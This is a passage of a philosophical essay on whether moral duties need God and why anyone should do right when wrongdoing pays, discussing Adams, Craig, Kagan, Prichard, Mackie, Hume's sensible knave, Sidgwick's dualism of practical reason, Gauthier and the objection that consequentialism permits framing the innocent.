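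Adams's followers have an explanation for why atheists recognize duties as well as anyone. Moral Apologetics' *Thinking Matters Talk* compares rightness to light. Just as people could tell light from darkness before physicists discovered that light is electromagnetic radiation, they can tell right from wrong without knowing that moral requirements are God's commands. The comparison explains how atheists can know their duties, but a command, unlike a light wave, normally has to reach someone as a command. Anscombe reports an older view that God's law reaches every adult through the knowledge of good and evil. Erik Wielenberg, an atheist, replies that psychopaths lack that knowledge, so on that view they would have no duties. Several theists answer him in *God and Ethics*, a collection of papers from *Religions*.

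Loftus (2025), in *Atheist Morality Without God*, quotes Louis Pojman's objection that if goodness already favours an act, God's command adds nothing. But a command may add something in the case of donating a kidney, because it could turn a good deed into a duty. Pojman's objection is much stronger for cruelty, where the victim's pain seems to be enough without a command. In a draft, Lowder makes the related complaint that divine command theory locates the wrongness of murder in its relation to God and not in the murder itself.

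In *Religion and the Queerness of Morality* (1986), George Mavrodes asked what duty would be like in a world without God. He took his description of that world from Bertrand Russell. People in it are accidental arrangements of atoms, death is the end of each of them, and eventually nothing they made will be left. The only benefits they can get are things like pleasure, health and a good name. Yet they have duties that require them to give up more of these benefits than they ever get back, and occasionally to give up their lives. Mavrodes thought it very strange, though not contradictory, that such duties should outrank everything else in a world where neither persons nor goodness was fundamental.

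A utilitarian would answer that the benefits a person gives up by doing their duty go to other people. Mavrodes asked why that should matter to the person who gives them up, and a utilitarian has to say that it just does. It is less clear that the size or age of the universe is relevant, since a drowning child needs help just as badly whether or not the sun will burn out.

### Craig and Kagan

William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher who often debates atheists, turns this sense of strangeness into an argument for God's existence. He says that if God does not exist, there are no objective moral values or duties, but that such values and duties do exist, and therefore so does God. Craig and Harris (2011), in *Is the Foundation of Morality Natural or Supernatural?*, agree on the second premise but disagree about the first. Craig defines "objective" there as valid and binding whatever human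 beings think.

Shelly Kagan of Yale was his opponent at Columbia University on 24 February 2009. According to *Is God necessary for morality?* (2012), Kagan addressed whether right and wrong would exist without God, setting aside whether atheists can behave well, since plainly they can. He said that wrong acts are wrong because they hurt people or fail to help them. In his view, moral duties are the rules that perfectly rational people would agree on for governing their society, a position that Moral Apologetics' *Debate* calls a social contract theory.

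Craig pressed Kagan on whether anything people do matters if the universe ends in cold and darkness. Kagan replied that a thing can matter without mattering forever. Stopping torture, for example, matters now to the person being tortured. This seems right, and it also answers a good part of Mavrodes's argument.

Kagan's account of duty is more open to attack. Anscombe would say that nobody has signed his contract, and that the perfectly rational people who would sign it do not exist. Kagan can reply that the authority comes from reason, not a signature. In a letter printed in Craig (2009), *Contemporary Moral Arguments*, a listener makes the point well by asking why, if people should be rational even if there is no God, the same can't be true of being moral. Nobody thinks that the rule against contradicting oneself needs a lawgiver. But a man who contradicts himself has made a mistake by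 his own standards, and it is not obvious that a man who keeps the lender's money has made the same kind of mistake.

Rule consequentialists could adopt Kagan's answer. Anyone who accepts Parfit's argument that rational people would choose the rules with the best results has a moral code and a reason to think it binding.

### God as a measuring rod

Theists have their own, older difficulty. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. The modern version is about God's commands. If God commands honesty because it is right, then his command didn't make it right. If honesty is right only because God commands it, then he had no moral reason to prefer it to lying, and could have commanded lying instead.

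Adams, Craig and others reply that God's commands are not arbitrary, because they come from his loving and just nature. They add that God consults no standard outside himself, because his nature is the standard of goodness. William Alston compared this to the old definition of the metre. A thing was one metre long if it matched a particular metal bar kept near Paris, and it made no sense to ask whether the bar itself was a metre long.

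Büttner and Dolby (2025), in *A Critique of the Neo-Platonist Theory of Moral Value*, argue that the comparison fails. People could find the metre bar without knowing what a metre was. Craig, however, says God is the standard because only a morally perfect being deserves worship, and this relies on the notion of moral perfection that the standard was meant to define. He can avoid the circle by describing God in other terms, such as the loving and compassionate being of the Bible, but then the definition of goodness no longer needs God. Büttner and Dolby imagine someone who defines a bachelor as anyone with the same sex and marital status as Dorian Gray. To use this definition, people must learn from Oscar Wilde's novel that Gray is an unmarried man. They can then define a bachelor as an unmarried man without mentioning Gray, and it makes no difference that he never existed. Similarly, once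 people know that goodness means being loving and compassionate, they can call a loving atheist good even in a godless universe.

Koons (2012), in *Can God's Goodness Save the Divine Command Theory from Euthyphro?*, objects that making God's nature the standard of goodness removes the features that would let anyone understand why that nature is good.

These arguments seriously weaken Craig's claim that goodness cannot exist without God. They weaken Adams's view less, because he was not defining a word. He compared his view to the discovery that water is H₂O, and he allowed that if there is no God, something else may turn out to fill the role of the Good. In *Responses*, Adams (2002) also quotes Martha Nussbaum's suspicion that his ethics depends less on God than he admits, since the two of them agree so often about what is good.

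Craig calls God a natural stopping point for moral explanation. Büttner and Dolby answer that a chain of reasons has to stop at a claim, such as "It is good to be compassionate", and that an atheist can stop there too. A utilitarian would probably stop at "Suffering is bad". This reply shows only that the two sides are in equal positions, although Craig had promised his audiences more than that. It doesn't explain why the borrower has to repay.

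### Prichard's complaint

Consequentialism sorts acts into right and wrong, but it does not explain why anyone is obliged to do what is right. *Elizabeth Anscombe on Rationalism* identifies a tension here. It reads Anscombe as holding that the form of consequentialism presupposes a divine legislator, while its content presupposes that there is none.

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard, who opposed utilitarianism, thought that explaining a duty by its benefits would make things worse. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), he considered two answers to someone who asks why he should keep a promise. One is that he will be happier if he does. If this convinces him, he will want to keep it, but he won't have learned that he has a duty to. The other is that keeping it will do some good. That shows he ought to keep it only if he already ought to do whatever good he can. Prichard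 concluded that an "ought" can be derived only from another "ought". He thought people who doubt a duty should look at the situation again, as they would recheck a sum.

His complaint counts against anyone who infers the borrower's duty directly from the social usefulness of repaying debts, as some readers of Hume or Kitcher might. It counts less against Sidgwick, who agreed that the utilitarian must start with an "ought" and believed he had found one.

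Prichard's deeper objection is that consequentialists give the wrong reason even if they reach the right answer. The borrower owes the lender the money because he borrowed it, not because society benefits from credit. Rule consequentialists have a partial reply, which John Rawls set out in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). A batter who asks for a fourth strike misunderstands baseball, and the umpire simply cites the rule. The people who write the rules decide whether three strikes make for a good game. Similarly, within the practice of lending, "You borrowed it" fully explains why the borrower must repay, and the benefits of credit are a reason to have the practice. This reply gets the borrower's reason right, but he can still ask what authority the practice has over him.

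### Where the authority might come from

Sidgwick, Parfit and Wielenberg hold that some moral truths are facts about neither nature nor God. Sidgwick thought a careful person could simply see that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe, and that a rational being should aim at good generally. Wielenberg calls his version godless normative realism. He and Craig debated whether this view gives morality a foundation in 2018, and the debate was published as a book. Wielenberg thinks that basic moral truths have no foundation and need none, and that theists say the same about God.

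If this view is correct, it gives consequentialists everything they need. The borrower has to pay because it is true that he ought to, and he is wrong if he thinks otherwise. *The Moral Argument for the Existence of God* (2025) argues that "relaxed" moral realism fails to rebut the theist.

The main difficulty is explaining how anyone could know such truths. Darwin remarked that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped people leave descendants, and it would be a coincidence if these were also the true ones. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that natural selection is unlikely to have favoured impartial concern for strangers, so people probably arrived at it by reasoning. That would make Sidgwick's principle more trustworthy than the feeling that one's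 own children come first. But this reply assumes that the reasoning is a reliable guide to moral truth.

Naturalists make moral facts less mysterious by identifying them with ordinary facts. A utilitarian naturalist might say that wrongness is the property of making people worse off than they could have been, just as water is H₂O. Investigators could then discover moral facts much as they discover facts about health. But someone can accept all of these facts and not care. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that, for any natural property, people can still sensibly ask whether something that has it is good. Büttner and Dolby raise a related objection to all such definitions. If "good" meant "adds to well-being", Kantians who disagree with utilitarians would just be misusing the word, and they don't seem to be.

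Some naturalists accept this drawback. Philippa Foot argued in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that moral duties give reasons only to people who care about justice or others' good, and that decent people take on these duties voluntarily. Lowder's draft also relied on "oughts" of this kind. His reviewer quoted Richard Joyce's example of telling someone to go to the café, which is good advice until he says he doesn't want coffee. A duty to repay a loan would lapse in the same way if the borrower cared about neither justice nor the lender's good.

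According to expressivists, someone who says "Stealing is wrong" is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing anything. Several important utilitarians have held views of this type. R. M. Hare thought that moral judgments were prescriptions a speaker is willing to apply to everyone, himself included, and tried to derive utilitarianism from that. J. J. C. Smart addressed his utilitarianism to people who already felt a general benevolence. If expressivism is right, nobody needs to find moral facts in the world, and moral claims are plainly connected to motives. Simon Blackburn adds that an expressivist can disapprove of people evading their debts even if they don't mind doing it, and so can say that they ought to pay regardless of how they feel.

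But then the borrower learns only that somebody disapproves of him. Expressivism also has a logical problem, which Peter Geach pressed in the 1960s. Someone may say, "If it is wrong to break promises, it is wrong to help Ruth break hers", without disapproving of anything. Expressivists must explain what "wrong" means in that sentence and how the sentence can be part of a valid argument. They have proposed many solutions, but none is generally accepted.

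Perhaps people themselves do the commanding. Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that calling an act wrong implies that the person who does it deserves punishment, if only from his own conscience. Stephen Darwall has more recently argued that moral duties are what people have the standing to demand of one another. On this view, the lender can demand his money without appealing to God. Stern, in *Divine Commands and Secular Demands*, finds this answer to Anscombe flawed. It is also uncomfortable for consequentialists because Darwall, repeating Prichard's complaint, thinks that the good results of making a demand do not give anyone the standing to make it.

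### Keeping the fiction

Mackie thought all these rescue attempts failed. He was an error theorist because he thought moral facts, if there were any, would have to bind everyone regardless of what they want. Such facts would be unlike anything else in the universe, and people would need a special faculty to detect them. He came surprisingly close to Craig's view, writing in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) that objective moral properties would be very unlikely to arise without an all-powerful god to create them.

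Error theory applies to consequentialism as well. If nothing is right, acts with the best consequences are not right either. An error theorist can still recommend rules for their consequences, as Mackie did, but only to people who want those consequences.

He also has to decide what to do about moral language. *Ethics Without Errors* examines proposals to abolish it and to replace it. In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Joyce suggests that people should keep moral language as a useful fiction. Someone who wants to get fit does better to tell himself that he *must* do fifty sit-ups, even though forty-nine would work just as well, because once he starts to bargain he will stop at thirty. Moral thoughts can protect people from temptation in the same way. The borrower who thinks "It would be wrong to keep this" is less likely to talk himself into keeping it, and over a lifetime he will probably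 be better off. Joyce's fictionalist pretends more than Chappell's, who believes that some acts really are right and only pretends that rights are basic.

The sit-ups show how such a fiction could work, and also its limits. Most people have at some point remembered that the target of fifty was made up. Joyce says that people can immerse themselves in the fiction and admit that it is false only when they are doing philosophy. But a strong enough temptation tends to make people admit it too. And the fiction has authority only over someone whose interests it serves, so a lender can't rely on it when the borrower is leaving the country.

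### Who sides with whom

Belief in God does not settle which of these views a person takes. The atheist philosopher James Sterba oversaw sixteen papers on whether ethics is possible without God, published in the journal *Religions* in 2025. In *Is an Ethics without God Possible?*, he points out that both theists and atheists disagree among themselves about whether an objective ethics needs God.

Gerald Harrison argues that all reasons for action, moral or not, require a god, though not necessarily the God of the monotheists. Whitley Kaufman requires only a transcendent source, which need not be a person or give commands. Huffling (2025), in *Can Ethics Exist Without God?*, follows Aquinas in finding morality in human nature, but thinks an atheist cannot explain why human nature has a purpose. Elif Nur Balci, drawing on the Mu'tazilite school of Islamic theology, largely agrees with Sterba's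 criticism of divine command theory but still concludes that objective morality ultimately needs God. Elliott Crozat thinks that ethics can do without God, but that it is reasonable to suppose he exists so that justice can be complete. Anne Jeffrey and Kelsey Maglio draw on Kant to reach a similar position, in which practical reason gives morality its authority and belief in God protects people from losing heart.

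Unbelievers also disagree among themselves. Richard Carrier holds that moral facts are the "oughts" that override all others for a rational agent, and that they exist in every possible universe containing such an agent. Yuanxin Liu trusts consensus more than gods. Johnson (2025), in *Whether God Exists Is Irrelevant to Ethics*, thinks that if moral nihilism is a danger, God is no help against it. *Is Theism Compatible With Moral Error Theory?* argues that a person could coherently believe both that God exists and that every moral claim is false.

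Sterba's contributors are not a representative sample. In a broader 2020 survey of academic philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 67 per cent towards atheism. Many must therefore hold both views, and Craig's first premise is a minority opinion among the people who study the question. The premise could still be true, but atheists who believe in binding duties are not rare or confused exceptions.

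### A question on the street

Most people have never read the philosophy on this question, but their beliefs about moral facts might still affect what they do. Liane Young and A. J. Durwin tested this in *Moral Realism as Moral Motivation* (2013). A canvasser collecting for a poor children's charity asked some passers-by whether they agreed that some things are just right or wrong wherever a person comes from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape morals, so that moral questions have no absolute answers. A control group heard neither question. People who heard the first question were about twice as likely to give as people in either of the other groups. In a second experiment, online, people who read a question favouring moral realism said they would give more to a charity of their choice than people who read one against it.

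The same year, Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak similarly reported that participants who had read an argument for moral relativism were more likely to cheat in a game with a prize than those who had read one for moral absolutism.

Neither study shows much about settled beliefs, since a sentence from a stranger does not change anyone's philosophy for long. Experiments in which a brief prompt has a large effect on behaviour often fail when other researchers repeat them with more people. The canvasser's first question may also have worked by reminding people that good and bad exist, just before he asked for money for children. But neither canvassing question mentioned God, so if the effect is real, an atheist who believes in moral facts could benefit from it. People who had just heard that morality has no absolute answers gave about as often as those who had heard nothing.

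## Why do right when wrongdoing pays?

Someone can believe he has a binding duty to repay a loan and still prefer to keep the money. Suppose the lender has died, a fire has destroyed the only copy of the agreement, and the lender's heirs know nothing about the debt. The borrower is known for his honesty. If he keeps quiet this once, he will be richer and his reputation will not suffer.

In the conclusion of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that no society could survive without respect for property. The knave generally follows the rules because honesty usually benefits him, but he breaks them when he can do so safely. He is a free rider, someone who takes the benefits of a cooperative norm while breaking it.

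The knave was awkward for Hume, who had just asked what use a moral theory could be unless it showed that doing our duty is always in our true interest. He thought nearly all the virtues pass this test. Drinking too much ruins a person's health, bad manners drive away his friends, and kindness is pleasant to feel and wins goodwill. Justice was the one exception he allowed, since an honest act can leave a person poorer.

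Hume had two replies to the knave. The first was that knaves tend to overreach. They plan to cheat in moderation, meet an unusual temptation, give in, and lose everyone's trust for good. The second was that even a knave who is never caught has given up the pleasure of thinking well of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws", although the best pleasures, such as conversation and study, cost almost nothing. A knave could take the first reply as advice to be more careful. The second works only on someone who would feel bad about cheating. Hume admitted that if a man feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy, it will be hard to find an answer that satisfies him.

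### What cheating costs

The knave's reasoning can be written as a sum. A purely calculating person cheats when

*G* > *p* × *P* + *C*

where *G* is his gain, *p* is the chance of detection, *P* is the penalty, including any damage to his reputation, and *C* is the cost in guilt, which he pays whether or not anyone finds out. A judging god adds a further expected cost. The table assumes a gain of 100, a penalty of 500 and guilt worth 20. The believer in the third row thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a divine punishment worth 1,000.

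| Situation | Expected penalty | Guilt | Expected divine punishment | Total cost | Does he cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of detection | 50 | 20 | 0 | 70 | Yes |
| 20% chance of detection | 100 | 20 | 0 | 120 | No |
| 10% chance, and he believes in a judging god | 50 | 20 | 50 | 120 | No |
| No chance of detection | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | Yes |

The numbers are only illustrative, and the model concerns motives, not justification. Hiring more police does not make theft more wrong, and the borrower still owes the same amount after the fire.

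For this person, a god who might punish him does the same work as a doubling of the police. But with no chance of detection, even the believer faces a total cost of only 70 and keeps the money, so his religion would have to threaten something worse or convince him more firmly. If hell is infinitely bad, any chance of it at all outweighs any gain, and no believer should ever cheat. Since plenty of them do, as Bayle noticed, most people presumably don't reason this way. (Whether watching gods and police make people more honest in practice is a matter for experiments.)

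Bentham's answer to the knave was to change his incentives. Harrison (2001), in *The Sanctions of Utilitarianism*, explains how Bentham classified sanctions, which give people a motive to comply, by their source. A man might drink less because he fears a hangover, a fine, his neighbours' contempt or hell-fire. A legislator who wants people to be happy can accept that they are selfish and set penalties so that stealing is not in their interest. Harrison calls this a political solution to a moral problem.

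If the law is to make wrongdoing unprofitable, a selfish legislator needs a reason to penalize it. Bentham at first had to hope for a benevolent ruler. He later preferred democracy, reasoning that if the greatest number hold power and pursue their own happiness, they will produce the happiness of the greatest number. That is less reassuring for anyone in the minority. And no legislator, however well motivated, can penalize someone for keeping quiet about a debt that nobody else knows of.

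### Training a conscience

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill divided the motives for acting morally, which he called sanctions, into external and internal ones. The external sanctions are the hope of favour and fear of displeasure from other people or from God, and any affection we have for them. The internal sanction is conscience, the pain we feel when we violate a duty. In people who were brought up well, conscience can be so strong that a serious wrong feels impossible. Mill saw no reason why utilitarians could not use both kinds of sanction. People who believe in a good God will expect him to approve of making others happy, and education can attach conscience to almost any rule, though Mill admitted that this includes absurd and harmful ones.

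That admission creates a problem, because a child who learns that adults trained him to feel guilty may grow up to dismiss the feeling. Mill thought that purely artificial moral feelings dissolve when people analyse them. He expected concern for the general happiness to last because it fits a wish people already have, to be in unity with others. People who work together get used to having shared aims, and equals can live together only if they consider everyone's interests. Mill thought that as legal privileges disappeared, more and more people would come to attend to others' good as naturally as they attend to the physical conditions of life. He was sure this feeling would be strong enough if schools, institutions and public opinion all taught it as they had once taught religion. He worried that it might be too strong and leave people too little freedom to be different.

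In the model, this education raises *C*. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, guilt has to rise from 20 to just over 50 to deter the borrower, and with no chance of detection it has to exceed 100. But Harrison points out that if conscience is only an unpleasant feeling, it works like the fear of a hangover. A borrower who saw his guilt this way would gladly take a pill to get rid of it. Someone who cared about the lender's heirs would refuse the pill, because the heirs would still be without their money. Mill's hope is more convincing if education produces people who care about others in this way.

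He conceded that conscience has no hold on people who don't feel it, and that only external sanctions can control them. He added that they would be no more obedient to any other moral theory. This seems right, since the threat of hell, which might control them, is also an external sanction.

### Sidgwick's two certainties

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick agreed with Mill that selfishness is usually a mistake even from a selfish point of view. People who think only about themselves are soon bored and enjoy their pleasures less, and he thought most people would be happier if they developed more sympathy. But he denied that sympathy could make duty and self-interest always coincide. There may be one or two people a man wouldn't want to live without, but duty may require him to die for strangers. If it requires him to sacrifice his family's happiness, his sympathy gives him a reason to refuse,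 since almost everyone feels more for a wife or child than for mankind. Sympathy also makes it painful to relieve misery that never ends. Other people could do the most good by working alone for results they will never see.

Sidgwick added that the gap between duty and self-interest is wider for utilitarians than for people who follow ordinary morality. Utilitarianism requires larger sacrifices, and when a utilitarian's duty is to break a commonly accepted rule, his neighbours' disapproval gives him a motive not to do it.

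Sidgwick thought that acting from self-interest was rational, not just tempting. If it were only tempting, none of this would trouble a moral philosopher much.

1. It is as certain as arithmetic that I ought to treat others as I think they ought to treat me, and to promote the happiness of all.
2. But I am a separate individual, and my own life concerns me in a way that other people's lives do not. It therefore also seems irrational to sacrifice my own happiness for any other end.
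3. Sometimes I cannot do both.
4. So unless something guarantees that they will agree in the end, my clearest convictions about what is reasonable contradict each other.

Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason. He explained that an egoist can avoid the argument for utilitarianism by claiming only that his happiness is the rational end for him, not that it is good from a universal point of view. In most situations egoism and utilitarianism agree, and reason supports doing one's duty. Where they conflict, reason would be "divided against itself" and would no longer move people either way, so they would follow whichever impulse was stronger. Sidgwick thought people would then have to give up the idea of making morality completely rational, but not morality itself.

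If God rewarded duty and punished its neglect, promoting the general happiness would always be in everyone's interest, and the conflict would disappear. Paley had relied on such a God, but Sidgwick would not assume one on ethical grounds alone. He examined his moral convictions and found no clear and certain conviction that duty will be rewarded. He did find a wish that it would be, but people wish for many things they never get. He allowed that belief in such a God might still be defensible. If scientists also accept some principles only because their other beliefs would not be coherent without them, it is harder to forbid moralists to do the same. He thought the question of whether scientists do this belonged to general philosophy and did not try to answer it.

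According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) entry, Sidgwick gave up his Cambridge fellowship in 1869 because he could no longer honestly subscribe to the Church of England's articles of faith. He preferred to look for evidence, and in 1882 he helped found the Society for Psychical Research. He and his wife Eleanor hoped to show that people survive death, which they thought was a vital support for morality. Their results were inconclusive, though Eleanor came to believe that he had communicated with her after his death in 1900.

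Sidgwick ended the first edition of his book by warning that if nobody could resolve the dualism, "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos", and its last word was "failure". He explained in the preface to the second edition that he had cut most of the final paragraph because readers objected to it so strongly. The new ending was calmer, but he still had not resolved the dualism.

### Hoping for help

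Immanuel Kant had taken the step that Sidgwick refused. He thought duty came from reason and would bind people whether or not God existed. But he also thought reason requires people to aim at what he called the highest good, in which those who deserve happiness have it. Nothing in nature ensures this, and people can sensibly aim only at what is possible. He concluded in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that they must assume a God who can bring it about.

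Reitan (2025), in *The Moral Hope Argument*, notes that Kant needs a sharp conflict between being good and being happy. If virtue is the most important part of happiness, as Aristotle thought, the conflict is much milder, and social progress might provide most of what Kant wanted from God. *The Right, the Good, and the Threat of Despair* traces Kant's argument to his refusal to require people to maximise the good. Kantians care about outcomes but must keep the moral law without compromise, so they have to hope that God will look after the outcomes. A consequentialist can change her plans when the results look bad, but she may still find, as Sidgwick did, that other people get all the benefit.

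John Hare, the son of R. M. Hare, described a different problem in *The Moral Gap* (1996). He thinks morality demands more than people can manage by their own efforts, so they need God's help to meet the demand. In his view, secular moralists can only lower the demand, exaggerate what people are capable of, or look for a substitute for God's help. Hooker lowers the demand, since he treats the burden of teaching a moral code as a reason against adopting it. Mill relied on people becoming capable of more. Hare treats such moves as evasions, but it seems reasonable to choose rules that people can keep. And if God's help enables believers to meet the demand, one would expect them to behave noticeably better than other people.

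Reitan defends a more modest argument, based on the work of the philosopher William James. James held that when evidence cannot settle a question, a person may believe the answer he hopes is true, provided both answers seem possible to him, he has to live by one or the other, and much depends on the choice. Reitan applies this to the hope that reality is fundamentally on the side of goodness. He argues that people who believe this are less likely to suspect that evolution or their upbringing has tricked them into being easy to exploit. He does not say that unbelievers are unreasonable, and the God he hopes for might not be able to reward anyone.

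An atheist could object that this is wishful thinking. *Holm Tetens on the Moral-Existential Argument for Theism* (Gasser, 2017) discusses a similar argument by Tetens. Gasser thinks that hoping for the redemption of the world can be rational, but that serious objections to theism make the hope weaker than Tetens supposes.

Hopes of this kind may well help someone who wants to do right and is losing heart, but they give the knave very little reason to do right. The knave would have reason to fear Kant's God if he believed in God, but Kant's argument for believing starts from a commitment to the highest good, which the knave does not share. Reitan offers him a life in harmony with the deepest truth about reality, but the knave prefers the money he can gain by doing wrong.

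### Is self-interest rational?

Some secular philosophers have tried to resolve the dualism by showing that Sidgwick's second certainty is an illusion. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) use the evolutionary argument that they also direct against favouring one's own children. Animals that looked after themselves left more descendants, so natural selection explains why people find self-interest compelling, whether or not it is rational, but does not explain impartial concern for strangers.

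Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, returns to an objection he made when an earlier article of the same title appeared. He argues that natural selection would not produce egoists either, but people who care about themselves and their relatives. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, asked if he would die to save his brother, said no, but he would for two brothers or eight cousins, whereas an egoist who doesn't care about his cousins would not die for any number of them.

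Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, accept that looking after oneself doesn't always help one's genes to spread, but reply that it nearly always does and that making sacrifices for strangers seldom does. Crisp also points out that the ability to add was useful to our ancestors, and nobody doubts for that reason that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that wrong arithmetic would have made our ancestors less likely to survive, whereas wrong moral beliefs need not have. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

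Even that may be generous. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that evolution undermines both principles or neither, so the dualism remains. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, warns utilitarians that an argument strong enough to discredit self-interest would also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. This is the most worrying objection, because natural selection obviously favored creatures that hate pain, and a utilitarian who gave up that belief would have very little left to recommend.

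Crisp has nevertheless come to doubt that self-interest is rational, for a different reason. He imagines two planets, one whose inhabitants throw away well-being for no reason and one whose inhabitants are completely unselfish. He finds the first group much easier to call irrational. But since equally capable philosophers disagree, he thinks he should suspend judgement.

Parfit made a different argument against egoism in *Reasons and Persons*. Egoists tell a young smoker that he should care about the pain he will suffer in forty years as much as about pain today, because it makes no difference *when* a pain occurs. Parfit asked why it should then make a difference *who* feels it. He also argued that being the same person over time consists only in connections between experiences, such as memories, which can be stronger or weaker. He wrote that he had once felt shut up in his own life, as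 if in a glass tunnel, and that accepting this view freed him from that feeling.

The passage is moving, but an egoist can accept its theory of personal identity and remain an egoist. Crisp observes that the egoist can say he wants his own connected series of experiences to go as well as possible. Parfit later judged that his argument about time had some force but was not decisive. By then he thought that self-interest and morality both provide reasons and that people can often weigh them against each other, so reason is not hopelessly divided. After a shipwreck, for example, you might be able to save either yourself or a stranger who would live slightly longer. Parfit thought act consequentialists would have to call saving yourself wrong, but that you would have sufficient reason to do it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that the stranger has an even stronger reason to want your help than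 you have to save yourself, and that your reason seems stronger only from your own point of view.

On Parfit's view, we can say that most knaves act against the balance of reasons. But a knave might claim to be an exception if he stood to gain a great deal from heirs so rich that they would hardly notice the loss.

Even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that the knave always has most reason to be impartial, he may have no desire to be. They distinguish *normative* reasons, which count in favour of an act, from *motivating* reasons, which require a desire. The borrower can have a normative reason to repay without having a motivating one, so proving that he is irrational will change what he does only if he minds being irrational.

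### Gauthier's traders

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to argue from what the knave already wants. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two kinds of selfish people. Straightforward maximisers cheat whenever they would gain by it. Constrained maximisers cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return, even if they could gain by cheating. Gauthier argued that a selfish person would do better to become a constrained maximiser, provided that people are "translucent", meaning that others can see their characters to some extent.

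The two traders who promised to exchange goods can show how this works. They got 3 each if both sent their goods and 1 each if neither did, while a lone cheat got 5 and his victim nothing. Suppose half of all traders are constrained and half are cheats. Two constrained traders recognise each other 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise they play safe and send nothing. A cheat fools a constrained trader 20 per cent of the time. The average results are:

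- constrained trader: ½ × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) + ½ × (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.7
- cheat: ½ × (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) + ½ × 1 = 1.4

Under these conditions, honesty is the better strategy. If cheats could fool people 40 per cent of the time, they would do better than constrained traders, averaging 1.8 to the constrained traders' 1.6.

Of all the secular replies, this one comes closest to persuading the knave, because it appeals only to his interests. It might persuade a young man who is deciding what sort of person to become and knows that he is a bad liar. It is less likely to persuade the borrower, who seemed honest enough to get the loan and now only has to decide whether to repay it. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit denied this with the example of a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber's threats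 will not work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is not. The borrower could likewise say that becoming honest was useful but staying honest now would be foolish.

Gauthier acknowledged that his morality also leaves out people who have nothing to offer in return. The weak creatures in Hume's thought experiment would be no safer with constrained maximisers than with ordinary ones.

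### Fear of hell

A believer could point out that an all-seeing God would move the knave when the philosophers could not. If the knave really expected to go to hell, he would tell the heirs about the debt that afternoon. But he would still be acting from prudence, only with hell now counted among his possible losses. Paley more or less accepted this when he said that dutiful people also consider what they will gain or lose in the next world. The Earl of Shaftesbury had earlier written that there is no more goodness in a man restrained by such fears than there is gentleness in a tiger on a strong chain. Reitan, himself a theist, similarly doubts that someone moved by a reward really wants to be moral.

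Many believers would agree, and say they keep their word out of love for God and their neighbour. That is a better motive than the knave's, though atheists can also act out of love for their neighbours.

Consequentialists should not make too much of this reply, because they judge by results. The heirs get their money whether the borrower repays out of goodness or fear. But fear of divine punishment restrains only people who believe in it, and a sensible knave would probably want to check whether the punishment is real.

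## Does judging by consequences permit what should never be done?

A crowd has decided who committed a murder in their town. The official in charge of the case knows the man is innocent, but she doesn't know who the killer is. If she lets him go, the crowd will riot and kill ten people. If she fakes evidence against him, the court will hang him and the crowd won't riot.

Most people think she must not do it, and most religions would forbid it. Religions have usually ruled out certain acts in advance. Philosophers have used cases like this one against utilitarians since at least 1947, when E. F. Carritt asked whether they would hang an innocent man as an example if some cruel crime became common and nobody could catch the criminals.

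### Ten lives against one

If framing the man leads to one death and refusing leads to ten, an act consequentialist concludes that, if nothing else differs, the official has a duty to frame him.

Of course, she can't be certain of any of this. Let *r* be the chance of a riot if she does nothing, *s* the chance that a hanging would prevent it, *e* the chance that the fraud comes out, and *L* the number of lives this would cost, for example because witnesses stop talking to the police. Framing him has the better expected result if

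10 × *r* × *s* > 1 + *e* × *L*

| Situation | Lives saved | Lives lost | Does she frame him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riot certain, hanging certain to work, no chance of exposure | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| *r* = 80%, *s* = 75%, *e* = 10%, *L* = 20 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| *r* = 50%, *s* = 60%, *e* = 20%, *L* = 20 | 3 | 5 | No |

Hanging an innocent man also leaves the real murderer free and teaches the crowd that threats work. An act consequentialist can therefore say that nearly every real official should refuse. But a critic can always change the numbers in the example so that the hanging again has the better consequences, and it seems odd that its wrongness should depend on the odds of exposure.

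On a two-level view like Hare's, the official shouldn't calculate the consequences, especially with a mob outside. Good training would make framing someone unthinkable to her, so she would refuse in all three situations. In the first, ten people would die and she would have acted wrongly, as the honest trader did when he sent his goods.

Rule consequentialists ask what would happen if people generally accepted a rule that let officials frame the innocent. Rawls imagined such an institution in his 1955 paper on rules and called it "telishment". Nobody would know whether a convict had done anything, or who would be next. The rule would also defeat its own purpose, because a hanging calms the crowd only if the crowd trusts the court, and nobody would trust a court known to hang innocent people. The practice could work only in secret, so it could not be part of a code that everyone accepts, and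 the official would act wrongly even in the first situation.

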